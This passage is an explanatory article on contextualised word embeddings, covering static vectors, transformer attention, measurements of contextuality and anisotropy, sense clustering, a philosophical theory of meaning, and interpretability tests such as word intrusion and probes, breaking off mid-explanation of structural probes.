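# The interpretability of contextualised word embeddings and what users' understanding of them is worth

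## How words become vectors, with and without context

A contextualised word embedding is the list of numbers a language model uses to represent one word in one particular sentence. It is called contextualised because the numbers depend on the sentence, so "bug" gets different numbers in a sentence about soup than in one about software. A language model is a program that, given some words, assigns a probability to every word that could come next or fill a gap. It can only do arithmetic, so it must first turn words into numbers. Mathematicians call a list of numbers a vector, and an embedding is a vector that represents a piece of text.

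The interpretability of these embeddings is, roughly, how well a person can tell what the numbers stand for. This is hard because a training procedure sets the numbers, by trial and correction over an enormous amount of text, without providing a list of what they mean. Contextualised embeddings grew out of a simpler kind, the static embedding, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence.

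### Meaning from neighbouring words

Both kinds rest on an idea from linguistics, the distributional hypothesis: words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, trace it to Martin Joos, Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth in the 1950s, and illustrate it with the word "ongchoi". Someone who has never met the word reads that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic, that it is superb over rice, and that its leaves go with salty sauces. Spinach and chard turn up in the same sort of sentence, so ongchoi is probably a leafy green. (It is water spinach.)

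The simplest way to turn this into numbers is to count how often other words appear within a few places on either side of a given word in a large body of text. Jurafsky and Martin give such counts from Wikipedia, and three of their columns are enough here.

| | near "computer" | near "data" | near "pie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 442 |
| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| digital | 1,670 | 1,683 | 5 |
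| information | 3,325 | 3,982 | 5 |

Each row is a vector. The full table has a column for every word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000 words, and most cells are zero. The table is clumsy but easy to read. For example, the last number in the row for "cherry" is the number of times "pie" appeared near "cherry".

To compare two words, one compares their rows. The obvious measure is the dot product, which multiplies the rows column by column and adds up the results. On these counts it goes badly wrong. "Cherry" and "strawberry" get 26,520, while "cherry" and "information" get 40,716, as if cherries had more to do with information than with strawberries. The trouble is that "information" has far larger counts, and the dot product, as Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, points out, is biased by the length of the vectors. Cosine similarity divides the length out:

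$$\cos(v, w) = \frac{v \cdot w}{|v|\,|w|}$$

Here $|v|$ is the length of the vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Cosine similarity depends only on the vectors' directions. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, perpendicular vectors score 0, and opposite vectors score −1. On the three columns above, "cherry" and "strawberry" now score more than 0.99, and "cherry" and "information" score about 0.02. Cosine similarity is the standard way to compare all kinds of embeddings.

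### One vector per word

In January 2013, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues at Google described the method that became famous as word2vec in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. Word2vec learns vectors by predicting words instead of counting them. One version, skip-gram, runs through a text and at each word predicts the words a few places before and after.

Every word in the vocabulary starts with two vectors of random numbers: an input vector $v$, for when the word stands at the centre, and an output vector $u$, for when it is a neighbour. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, define the probability of finding the neighbour $o$ near the centre word $c$ as

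$$p(o \mid c) = \frac{\exp(u_o \cdot v_c)}{\sum_w \exp(u_w \cdot v_c)}$$

A large dot product between the two vectors means a high probability. Training repeatedly adjusts the vectors so that the neighbours that really occurred become more probable. The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, which makes it very slow to compute. Mikolov and colleagues therefore proposed negative sampling, which trains the vectors only to separate the real neighbour from a few words drawn at random. With a large body of text, two to five random words per example are enough.

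Words with similar meanings end up with similar vectors, even though the procedure makes no explicit use of meaning. If "beetle" and "cockroach" both often occur near "crawl" and "kitchen", training pushes their vectors towards large dot products with the same output vectors, so the two end up pointing in much the same direction. *An Analysis on the Learning Rules of the Skip-Gram Model* (2020) describes this effect as convergence, in which training draws together the vectors of words that share contexts. The input vectors are the static embeddings, and they typically contain a few hundred numbers, compared with tens of thousands in the count vectors.

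In the best-known result on analogies, Mikolov and colleagues subtracted the vector for "man" from the vector for "king", added the vector for "woman", and found that the nearest word was "queen". They had excluded the three input words from the possible answers, so the arithmetic is a little less exact than its fame suggests. Apidianaki (2023) reports in the survey *From Word Types to Tokens and Back* that accuracy falls a long way when those words are included.

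A more serious limitation is that word2vec stores one vector per spelling, so "mouse" has the same vector whether it means the rodent or the computer device. Apidianaki shows that this also affects the words around it. The rodent sense pulls "mouse" towards "rat" and "cat", and the computer sense pulls it towards "keyboard" and "screen", so "rat" and "keyboard" end up closer together than their meanings justify. More training text does not help, because it also contains both uses.

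A static vector may also blend a word's senses unevenly. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) lists the nearest neighbours of "play" under GloVe, another static method. They include "game", "players", "football" and "multiplayer", but the theatrical sense is missing, presumably because sport is a more common subject in the training text. Rarer senses still leave some trace in the vector. Apidianaki cites 2018 work by Arora and colleagues, who found that a static vector is approximately a sum of vectors for the separate senses, and that a mathematical technique can recover them. Without that technique, a program that looks up the vector gets only the mixture.

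### A new vector for every sentence

The remedy was to stop giving a word a vector and give one to each occurrence of it. Liu, Kusner and Blunsom (2020), in *A Survey on Contextual Embeddings*, state the difference formally. A static embedding is a row in a table: find the word, read off the row $e$. A contextualised embedding is the output of a function that takes in the whole text,

$$h_i = f(e_1, e_2, \ldots, e_N)$$

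where $h_i$ is the vector for the word at position $i$ and the $e$'s are the static vectors of all $N$ words. Changing one word can therefore change the vectors of all the others.

ELMo, which Peters and colleagues published in February 2018, was the first widely known model of this sort. It combined a network that processes the sentence from left to right with one that processes it from right to left. The nearest match for "play" in a sentence about baseball was in another sentence about sport, while the nearest match for "play" in a sentence about Broadway was in one about actors. Peters and colleagues also tested ELMo by averaging its vectors for each dictionary sense of a word over labelled examples, then assigning each new occurrence to the sense with the nearest average. This method scored 69.0 out of 100, against 65.9 for always picking the first sense in the dictionary. The gain on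 these fine-grained distinctions was modest, but ELMo had no special training for the task, and the best specialised system in the comparison scored only 70.1.

### Inside a transformer

Later models mostly use another kind of network, the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. Much later work built on two transformers from 2018, OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT. GPT learned by predicting the next word from the words before it. BERT, presented in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), learned by filling gaps. Its training procedure selected 15% of the units of text, hid most of them, and had the model predict the originals from the context on both sides.

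A transformer first splits text into tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. Common English words are usually one token each, but other languages need more tokens per word. In the 2026 draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy.

The program then looks up each token in a table of learned vectors, which has about 30,000 rows in BERT. These vectors are static embeddings, much like word2vec's, so the entry for "bug" is the same in every sentence. The program adds a second vector to each one to encode the token's position, because the next step does not otherwise depend on word order.

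That next step is attention, and it is where context comes in. Jurafsky and Martin describe it as at bottom a weighted sum. The new vector for token $i$ is

$$a_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, x_j$$

where the $x$'s are the current vectors of the tokens in view, including token $i$ itself, and the weights $\alpha$ are positive and add up to 1. In the simplest version a token gets a large weight if its vector has a large dot product with that of token $i$. Real transformers first multiply each vector by three learned tables of numbers to get three variants of it, with the names query, key and value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines the weight, and the sum runs over the values. Several such computations, or heads, run side by side (eight in the original transformer), each with its own learned tables, so that one head can respond to grammar, say, while another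 responds to topic. The useful context may be some way off. In a textbook example about someone who walks along a pond and notices a tree along the bank, "pond" settles what kind of bank it is from nine words away.

The program adds the result of attention to the token's existing vector, passes the sum through a small network that handles each token separately, and adds the network's output to that sum. This completes one layer. The output has as many numbers as the input, so a second layer can repeat the procedure on it with its own learned weights. The original transformer stacked six layers with vectors of 512 numbers, and the smaller version of BERT has twelve layers with vectors of 768. According to Jurafsky and Martin, a transformer may now have from 12 to 96 layers or more.

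Each layer produces a new vector for each token. A ten-token sentence in the smaller BERT therefore has 120 contextualised embeddings, containing 92,160 numbers in total. Because a word has a different embedding at each layer, one has to say which layer an embedding comes from. Researchers also call these vectors activations or hidden states.

A token's vector also depends on which other tokens the model can attend to. BERT attends to tokens on both sides, while GPT attends only to earlier ones. Apidianaki introduces the subject with the sentences "There is a bug in my soup" and "There is a bug in my code". BERT can give "bug" a different vector in each sentence. GPT gives it identical vectors at every layer, because the sentences do not differ until the last word, and only the vectors for that word and any that follow can reflect the difference. Today's chat systems mostly work from left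 to right, as GPT did. They compute vectors like these at every layer for each token of the user's question and each token of the answer as they produce it.

### A worked example

Small numbers make the mechanism easier to see. Suppose that an embedding has only two entries, the first for insects and the second for software, and that the static vectors are these:

- bug = (0.5, 0.5)
- soup = (1, 0), because a bug in soup is an insect
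- code = (0, 1)

The static vector for "bug" merges the word's senses, so it has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both "soup" and "code", although "soup" and "code" have a similarity of 0 with each other.

Now put "bug" in context, in the two-word texts "soup bug" and "code bug". The neighbour comes first, so the example works for GPT as well as for BERT. Let attention put a weight of 0.6 on the word itself and 0.4 on its neighbour:

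- after "soup": 0.6 × (0.5, 0.5) + 0.4 × (1, 0) = (0.7, 0.3)
- after "code": 0.6 × (0.5, 0.5) + 0.4 × (0, 1) = (0.3, 0.7)

The dot product of the two results is 0.42 and each has a squared length of 0.58, so their cosine similarity is 0.42 / 0.58, or about 0.72. With a static embedding it would be 1, since both uses of "bug" would have the same vector. The vector for the "bug" in the soup now has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with "soup" and only 0.39 with "code".

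In a model like BERT, the first layer also moves the vector for "soup", by the same rule, to (0.8, 0.2). A second layer applies the weights again, moving "bug" to (0.74, 0.26) in one text and (0.26, 0.74) in the other. The similarity between the two "bug" vectors drops to about 0.63.

The example uses arbitrary weights, whereas a real model computes them for each text. It also omits the small network and the additions that complete a layer. Its most misleading feature is that its axes have names. Readers can see that (0.7, 0.3) means a bug that is mostly an insect, just as they could see that a column of counts was headed "pie". The entries of a learned embedding have no such labels. Apidianaki lists this as a shortcoming of static embeddings, and contextualised embeddings share it. For the bug in the soup, BERT produces 768 numbers at each of twelve layers, with no indication of which, if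 any, relate to insects.

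## How much context changes a word's vector

A model that computes a new vector for every occurrence of a word might still produce nearly the same vector each time the word has the same sense. BERT could have one vector for insect bugs and another for software bugs, with tiny differences within each group. Alternatively, the vector could depend mostly on the surrounding sentence and very little on the word itself. The first case would be easier to interpret, since a few stable vectors per word are almost as easy to list as one.

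In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) proposed the measurements that much later work starts from. The paper compares ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 using sentences from SemEval, a series of public tests for language software, from 2012 to 2016. These sentences were useful because the same words appear in different settings. For example, in one sentence a panda dog runs along a road, and in another a dog tries to get bacon off its back. Ethayarajh kept only words that appeared in at least five different contexts, and compared each model's layers with its input layer, before attention has been applied.

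### Three measures and a correction

Self-similarity is the average cosine similarity between a word's vectors in different sentences. If word $w$ occurs in $n$ contexts and $x_j$ is its vector in the $j$th, all at the same layer, then

$$\text{SelfSim}(w) = \frac{1}{n^2 - n} \sum_j \sum_{k \neq j} \cos(x_j, x_k)$$

A static embedding scores 1. The more the context changes the vectors, the lower the score.

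Intra-sentence similarity compares the words of one sentence with each other. For a sentence of $n$ words with vectors $h_1, \ldots, h_n$, it is the average cosine similarity between each vector and their mean $\bar{s}$:

$$\text{IntraSim}(s) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \cos(\bar{s}, h_i)$$

Intra-sentence similarity helps to show what kind of change context makes. When self-similarity is low but intra-sentence similarity is high, the model is pulling all the words of a sentence towards one point. When both are low, each word gets a vector that suits the sentence but stays distinct from those of its neighbours.

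Maximum explainable variance asks how well one fixed direction could stand in for all of a word's vectors. Put the vectors side by side in a table and find the single direction that accounts for as much of their total squared length as possible. The measure is that direction's share:

$$\text{MEV}(w) = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

The $\sigma$'s are the table's singular values, ordered from largest to smallest. Their squares give the amounts along successive perpendicular directions. A score of 1 would mean that a static embedding could perfectly replace the contextualised ones.

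All three scores need a correction because a model's vectors may crowd into a narrow range of directions, which researchers call anisotropy. Ethayarajh gives the example of a word with a self-similarity of 0.95. Context barely changes the word's vector if two random words have an average similarity of 0, but changes it a great deal if that average is 0.99, because the word's vectors in different sentences are then less alike than the vectors of two random words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average for random words in the same layer, which gives a corrected score of 0.95 in the first case and −0.04 in the second. For maximum explainable variance, the correction is to subtract the share of variance that one direction explains in the vectors of randomly chosen words.

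### What the measures showed in 2019

The crowding was severe. In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between two random words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose to almost 1 in the last layer. BERT and ELMo also had crowded vectors in every layer above the input, and these were generally more crowded in higher layers.

After the correction, self-similarity fell from the lower layers to the higher ones in all three models. In GPT-2's last layer, a word's vectors in different contexts were barely more similar to each other than to those of any other word. The words that varied most, which in ELMo were "and", "of", "'s", "the" and "to", were not the ones with many meanings.

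The models differed in intra-sentence similarity, which is how alike the vectors of words in the same sentence are. In ELMo, these vectors became more similar in the upper layer. In BERT, they became less similar in the higher layers but remained more alike than the vectors of random words. In most layers of GPT-2, they were no more alike than the vectors of random words, so a model can evidently use context without making the vectors of neighbouring words similar.

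In the most quoted result, a single static vector explains, on average, less than 5% of the variance in a word's contextualised vectors, in every layer of every model. Ethayarajh concluded that even the best static embeddings would be a poor replacement for contextualised ones. The figure is somewhat suspect because it is hard to reconcile with the formula. When a word's vectors have equal lengths, the formula can never give less than their uncorrected self-similarity, because the direction of their average accounts for at least that share of their squared length. The two vectors for "bug" in the earlier worked example have a cosine similarity of 0.72, and the direction halfway between them accounts for 86% of their squared length.

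In layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, even random words have a cosine similarity of about 0.6, so the uncorrected share should be above 60% there unless the vectors' lengths vary greatly. The paper reports about 30%. Perhaps the software subtracted each word's average vector before looking for the best direction, as programs for this kind of analysis usually do. In that case the figures show that a word's vectors scatter around their average in many directions, with none dominating, but not how far the vectors are from that average. One needs to know that distance before replacing the vectors with their average.

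Another result in the same paper suggests that a fixed vector retains a good deal of information. Ethayarajh used the best single direction for each word as a static embedding and compared it with two other static methods, GloVe and FastText, on nine standard tests. Three of these tests illustrate the results, with higher scores being better.

| Static vectors from | Word similarity (SimLex999) | Word relatedness (WS353) | Analogies (MSR) |
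|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.194 | 0.339 | 0.312 |
| FastText | 0.239 | 0.432 | 0.289 |
| BERT, layer 1 | 0.315 | 0.394 | 0.389 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.233 | 0.325 | 0.307 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.140 | 0.113 | 0.021 |

BERT's first layer yields better static vectors than its last, and better ones than GloVe on all three of these tests. So combining a word's contextualised vectors into one works fairly well in BERT's early layers and badly in GPT-2.

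### A few dimensions can dominate the cosine

Two years later, *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) raised a more basic objection, to cosine similarity itself. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each entry, or dimension, of the vectors, so each dimension's contribution can be calculated. Timkey and van Schijndel did this for 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens in BERT, GPT-2 and two related models, RoBERTa and XLNet, all of which have 768-dimensional vectors. Three dimensions supplied 97% of the average similarity in GPT-2's last layer, and one supplied more than 99% in XLNet's eleventh layer. Word2vec and GloVe had no such dominant dimensions.

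The worked example shows how this happens if every word's vector gets a third entry of 10. "Soup" becomes (1, 0, 10) and "code" becomes (0, 1, 10), and their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.99. The similarity between the two vectors for "bug" rises from 0.72 to 0.998. Subtracting a baseline does not fix the problem. If "soup" and "code" serve as the random words, the corrected self-similarity of "bug" drops from 0.72 to about 0.01, although context affects the word exactly as much as before. A reader would wrongly conclude that the two uses of "bug" are barely more alike than two random words.

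Something like this seems to have happened in the 2019 measurements. When Timkey and van Schijndel repeated them without the five most dominant dimensions of each layer, the average similarity of random words was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model. Self-similarity was high in all layers, including the GPT-2 layers where a word's vectors in different sentences had seemed no more similar than those of random words. The upper layers adapt a word's vector to its sentence but also preserve which word it is.

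To test whether the dominant dimensions are large because the model relies on them, Timkey and van Schijndel set single dimensions to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dimensions that dominate the cosine made very little difference. In BERT, the mismatch between a dimension's influence on the cosine and its effect on predictions was milder. Many of the dominant dimensions responded mainly to full stops or to the first position in the text.

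Standardising each dimension fixes this problem. Subtracting a dimension's average over a large sample of text and dividing by its standard deviation makes every dimension vary on the same scale. After this step, cosine similarities agreed better with human ratings of word similarity in nearly every layer, and the last layers did about as well as the middle ones. The vectors already contained this information, but cosine similarity hardly reflected it without standardisation.

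### Crowding in newer models

Researchers disagree about what causes the crowding. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) reports it in models with quite different training tasks, and in transformers for data other than text, and concludes that it is inherent to the architecture. *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (Machina and Mercer, 2024) gives a counterexample in the larger Pythia models, which are transformers whose vectors spread evenly. One clear counterexample refutes the claim that all transformers crowd their vectors, though they could still have a strong tendency to do so. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk, 2025) attributes part of the crowding to Adam, a standard procedure for adjusting a model's weights during training, and reports better embeddings from a modified version.

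It is also unclear whether crowding is a fault. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that vectors cannot always both form clusters and spread evenly, and that concentration in a few directions may help a model generalise. For someone interpreting the vectors, crowding matters mainly because it distorts the measurements.

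This crowding of vectors persists in recent models. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, examined 21 models and found that random vectors had an average similarity of 0.99 in two from 2025, Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B. These belong to the two families that best transferred what they had learned in English to other languages, so the crowding had not made them bad models. In certain layers, two directions held 98% of the variance.

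The directions outside those two also held interesting information. Holmström and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict a chosen property from the vectors, to identify which of ten languages a text was in. In the affected layers, probes that used only the remaining 2% of the variance were right 96 to 99% of the time, while those that used only the main directions did no better than guessing.

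Models of program code show the same crowding. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports average similarities of 0.74, 0.84 and 0.94 for random pairs in three such models, even at each model's least crowded layer. The amount of crowding varies a lot between models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares six recent large models and reports about sixty times as much anisotropy in GPT-OSS-120B as in the next highest, apparently in their input vectors.

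These all measure crowding. Nobody seems to have rerun the self-similarity measure on models from 2025 and 2026, so it is uncertain how much a word's vector varies in the systems people now use, and the 2019 percentages are a poor guide.

A word's vector also depends on whether the model attends to words on both sides or only to earlier ones. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried to use the vector of each word in five-word sentences to predict properties such as whether the object was a living being. This worked from any position in BERT, but in Llama, which attends only to earlier words, it worked badly from positions before the word whose property was being predicted. Extra training that let Llama attend in both directions made its vectors capture later context better, but they captured earlier context less well and became more crowded in every layer.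 Further training on whole sentences largely repaired the loss.

### Senses as clusters

Ethayarajh concluded from the 2019 results that these models do not assign each word a vector from a finite list of senses. If they did, a word like "the", which has hardly any senses, would have nearly the same vector in every context. The low explainable variance also seemed to support this conclusion.

The argument from "the" rules out a model that stores one vector per sense and copies it out, but it does not rule out clusters. A word's vectors can form a cluster for each sense without any two vectors being identical, and there is good evidence that they often do. *Explaining Contextualization in Language Models using Visual Analytics* (Sevastjanova, Kalouli and colleagues, 2021) cites two studies from 2019, by Reif and colleagues and by Wiedemann and colleagues, which found that contextualised vectors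 generally cluster by word sense. ELMo's success at assigning words to the nearest sense average, described in the previous section, would be hard to explain if they did not.

Grindrod (2026), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, describes work from 2020 by Nair and colleagues, who averaged BERT's vectors for each sense of a word and compared the distances between these averages with human judgements. Senses that people considered related tended to lie close together, and unrelated senses far apart.

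Sevastjanova and colleagues examined which words' vectors vary most in BERT, using 496 words in 800 sentences. Place names and words with a single meaning, such as "rabies", were among the most stable. Words with several different meanings, such as "set" and "field", were among the least stable, as were prepositions from the middle layers upwards. Modal verbs and quantifiers, such as "must" and "every", came in between, although their contribution to a sentence depends heavily on the surrounding words. Neither the number of senses nor the variety of contexts explained the whole pattern. The study used plain cosine similarity, so dominant dimensions may have distorted the results, but the contrast between "rabies" and "set" is what one would expect if sense is one of several influences.

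A list of senses is therefore a fair summary of where a word's vectors tend to lie. It omits differences between occurrences with the same sense, which account for nearly all the variation in the vectors of a word like "the".

### A theory of meaning drawn from the transformer

Philosophers of language argued about context long before transformers existed. If someone paints a plant's brown leaves green, "The leaves are green" will be true on some occasions and false on others, though the words keep their dictionary meanings. Contextualists hold that this is normal, and that context can alter what any word contributes to a sentence. Semantic minimalists reply that words have standing meanings, which combine into a literal meaning for the sentence, whatever else a speaker conveys.

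Two other positions are more extreme. Radical contextualists think a word's stored meaning is the wrong kind of thing to be part of what a sentence expresses, so it must always be turned into something else first. Meaning eliminativists think there are no stored word meanings, and that people rely instead on general knowledge or memories of past uses.

Grindrod asks which of these views a transformer would bear out. The argument starts from an assumption, that the model succeeds in interpreting sentences and that its contextualised embeddings are the interpretation. It then goes roughly as follows:

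- Attention modifies the vector of every word, and nothing in the word's input vector has to call for the change. "Green" gets the same treatment as "here", which obviously needs a context. This is contextualism.
- The process nevertheless begins with a fixed vector for each word. That vector has the same number of entries as the contextualised ones and appears to carry meaning in the same way, so radical contextualism and eliminativism do not fit.
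- The fixed vector almost never gets through the layers unchanged. A word has a standing meaning, as minimalists say, but what it means in a sentence is practically always something else.

Grindrod calls this mixed position the transformer theory. It also differs from minimalism on the meaning of whole sentences. The words in "Birds fly" get different vectors when a sentence about London comes first, so "Birds fly" has no obvious fixed meaning in the model.

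The theory also combines two accounts of polysemy, where one word has several related senses ("book" can mean an object or a text). One account holds that a word has a core meaning that context modifies, and the other that its uses fill a continuous region of possible meanings. In a transformer, the input vector is the core, and the contextualised vectors that can come from it make up the region.

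BERT has one input vector for a word even when the word's meanings are unrelated. A dictionary would separate "rock" the stone from "rock" the music, but the nearest neighbours of BERT's single vector for "rock" include "stone", "pop", "punk" and "boulder".

Someone who doubts that language models interpret anything will reject this theory's starting assumption. Grindrod offers such readers a weaker version, in which the transformer is only a scientific model of how interpretation could work. A harder problem is that a word has a contextualised embedding at every layer, and the top layers of a model like GPT-2 serve to predict the next word. A vector that is good for prediction may represent the current word's meaning poorly, and GPT-2's last layer did yield bad static embeddings. The theory would be stronger if it specified the layer at which interpretation is complete.

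The step about standing meanings also needs evidence, because two vectors can have the same number of entries and hold quite different information. The input vectors might do little more than identify each word, with attention and the model's later steps supplying all the meaning.

### What the input vectors contain

Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, tested that possibility on RoBERTa-base, a 2019 relative of BERT. They used a standard algorithm to sort the 50,265 vectors in its input table, each 768 numbers long, into 200 clusters of nearby vectors, and then examined the clusters by eye.

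Seventy-four clusters held mostly word fragments, symbols or variants of a single word, and were set aside. Some of the others grouped words by grammar or spelling, such as a cluster of words ending in "-ing". But 67 clearly grouped words by meaning, including clusters for countries, clothing, family relations, time zones and smells, and one for vampires, monsters and dragons. Some reflected facts about the world more than about language, such as the one that contained Trump, Obama and Putin.

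People labelling clusters by eye can see the patterns they hope to find, so Grindrod and Grindrod added a statistical test. Psychologists have published ratings of thousands of words for pleasantness, concreteness, the age at which people learn them, how taboo they are, and how far their form resembles their meaning (as in "fizzle"). If the clusters were unrelated to meaning, the ratings within a cluster would look like those of a random set of words. For each cluster and each kind of rating, Grindrod and Grindrod therefore drew 100,000 random sets of the same size. They counted the cluster as sensitive to that kind of rating only if its ratings were less probable than those of almost all the random sets.

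One cluster contains "horrible", "bizarre", "ridiculous" and "disgusting". Of its 340 rated words, 79% have a pleasantness score below 4, compared with 18% of all the rated words. No random set came anywhere near that. The totals were:

| Rating | Sensitive clusters, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Concreteness | 60 |
| Age of learning | 36 |
| Pleasantness | 27 |
| Resemblance of form to meaning | 9 |
| Taboo | 6 |

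73 clusters were sensitive to at least one rating. Chance would produce almost none, because the threshold was about 5 in 100,000 and there were only 1,000 tests. Some of the smaller numbers are still doubtful. Grindrod and Grindrod dismiss two of the taboo clusters as sampling errors, and suspect that the form-and-meaning result reflects something like word length. A cluster may also be sensitive to a rating only because it tracks something related. For example, a cluster of medical terms scored as unusual for taboo, probably because of words like "cancer".

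The main result does not depend on those details. RoBERTa's input vectors hold a good deal of information about meaning before the model adds any context, which supports Grindrod's claim about standing meanings for at least one model. The study did not measure how much of that information survives in the contextualised vectors, or how much the later layers add.

### Reading vectors that keep changing

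The RoBERTa clusters are about as close as a transformer comes to having a dictionary. Someone can sort the input table once, label the groups, and then look up any word in it. That would cover the whole of a word2vec model, but it covers only the vectors a transformer starts with, before context changes them. Looking up "rock" will not show whether the current sentence is about geology or music.

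Contextualised vectors can't be looked up in a table. A reader has to run the model on the sentence, choose a layer, and take the resulting vector. To interpret a similarity score, the reader also needs a sample of other vectors from the same layer, because 0.95 can mean that two vectors are nearly identical or that they are less similar than a random pair from that layer. If the sentence changes, the reader has to start again. Averages and sense clusters save some of this work, but they discard what the particular sentence contributed, which is usually what the reader wanted to find out. A practical method of interpretation therefore has to work on vectors nobody has seen before.

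## What makes a representation interpretable, and how this is tested

Suppose a program takes the vector for "bug" in a new sentence and reports that it stands for an insect. For this report to be a good interpretation, a person has to be able to understand it (readability), the vector has to contain that information (presence), and the model has to use the information to produce its output (use).

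Clarity, correctness and use by the model are independent conditions, except that a model can't use a property its vectors don't contain. An interpretation can be clear but wrong, or correct but irrelevant to what the model does next. Clarity makes an explanation plausible, but a faithful explanation must also match what the model represents and uses.

### Who the reader is

A representation that one person can understand may mean nothing to another. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) distinguishes explainability from interpretability in a narrow sense. Explainability is explanation for end users and other people affected by a system's decisions, such as telling a patient why a system diagnosed a disease. Interpretability in the narrow sense is explanation for theorists, such as telling researchers how a language model encodes the world, and it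 can be quite technical.

*Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models* (López-Otal, Gracia and colleagues, 2025), a review of 160 studies of linguistic knowledge in these models, distinguishes interpretability from explainability differently. It defines explainability as accounting in human terms for how a model did a task, and interpretability as going through the mechanism step by step. It also notes that the literature sometimes uses the two words interchangeably. On Chalmers's definition, most of the tests below are for theorists. A linguist can learn a good deal from a probe that finds the subject of a verb, but a patient would learn very little from it.

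Even for a theorist, a list of the concepts in a vector may leave out what matters most. Chalmers gives the example of a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active. The system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". A theorist therefore also needs to know the proposition, which is the whole claim that the concepts make up, and the system's attitude to it. For example, the proposition that banks often deny loans to a certain group could be part of the system's model of the world, a goal, or a supposition made for the sake of argument.

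The example of the bug in the soup raises the same problem. "There is a bug in my soup", "There is no bug in my soup" and "If there is a bug in my soup, I will complain" all use the insect sense of "bug", so identifying that sense perfectly would not tell the sentences apart.

Chalmers defines propositional attitudes loosely enough that they do not require a mind. Under this definition, even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim at 70. This lets him avoid the dispute over whether language models have beliefs or goals.

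Some methods can already recover propositions on a small scale. Chalmers describes work from 2021 by Belinda Li and colleagues, who gave a network sentences about a miniature world and trained probes to tell whether, for example, the chest contained the key. Attitudes are harder to recover because training a probe requires examples with known answers, and nobody has an independent record of a model's goals, whereas a key's location is easy to record.

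### Readability and the odd word out

*From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) describes word intrusion as the de facto standard for judging whether an embedding's dimensions are interpretable. Chang and colleagues introduced the test in 2009 for topic models, programs that sort the vocabulary of a collection of documents into topics.

*Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015) explains the procedure. The experimenter chooses one dimension, ranks the vocabulary by value on that dimension, and takes the top four words. A fifth word, the intruder, comes from the bottom half of the ranking. It must also be in the top tenth for some other dimension, which excludes words with low values on every dimension. A judge sees the five words in random order and tries to pick out the intruder.

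*SEMIE* (2021) gives this example:

- hyundai, crumbled, spectra, suzuki, kia

The intruder is "crumbled", since the other words relate to cars. A judge who guesses has a one in five chance of being right, so guessing on 25 items would give about five correct answers. If judges find the intruder much more often than that, the top words of those dimensions have something in common that people can see.

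The example also shows how much the result depends on the judge. Someone who doesn't know that Kia made a car called the Spectra might take the word for the plural of "spectrum" and pick it as the odd one out.

*Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) points out that word intrusion is expensive, because each evaluation needs human judges, and that it shows only whether a dimension is interpretable, not how interpretable it is. Using a language model as the judge can reduce the expense. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022) found that GPT-3.5's results on the test were consistent with those of three human annotators. Each item was run five times with the intruder in different positions, so that word order would not affect the score. The paper also found that a dimension is usually interpretable in only one direction. The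 words with the highest values may share a theme while those with the lowest values do not, or the reverse.

Word intrusion examines only the extremes of a dimension. The top four words may be clearly related even if the values of the thousands of other words follow no recognisable pattern. The test also needs a fixed list of words to rank. Static embeddings provide one, but with contextualised embeddings the experimenter must rank occurrences of words in particular sentences.

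### Presence and probes

To find out whether a property is present in a model's vectors, researchers train a probe. They run the model on sentences in which they know the property of each word, such as whether it is a noun or a verb, and collect the vectors. Without changing the model, they then train a small classifier to predict the property from the vector, and test it on new sentences. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

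$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(A h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the word's vector, and $A$ is a table with one row of weights for each possible answer. Each answer's score is a weighted sum of the vector's entries plus a constant from $b$, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A linear probe can do little processing, so when it succeeds, the information must be fairly easy to extract from the vector.

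A more ambitious probe tests for the grammatical structure of a whole sentence. Linguists often represent this structure as a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about this research, uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food". "Store" is next to "was", but the chef, not the store, was out of food. In the tree, "chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links away, through "to", "went" and "chef".

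Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether distances between a model's vectors match these distances in the tree. They did not expect the raw distances to match, because a vector also has to hold information unrelated to grammar. Their probe therefore transforms the vectors with a learned table of numbers, $B$, before measuring:

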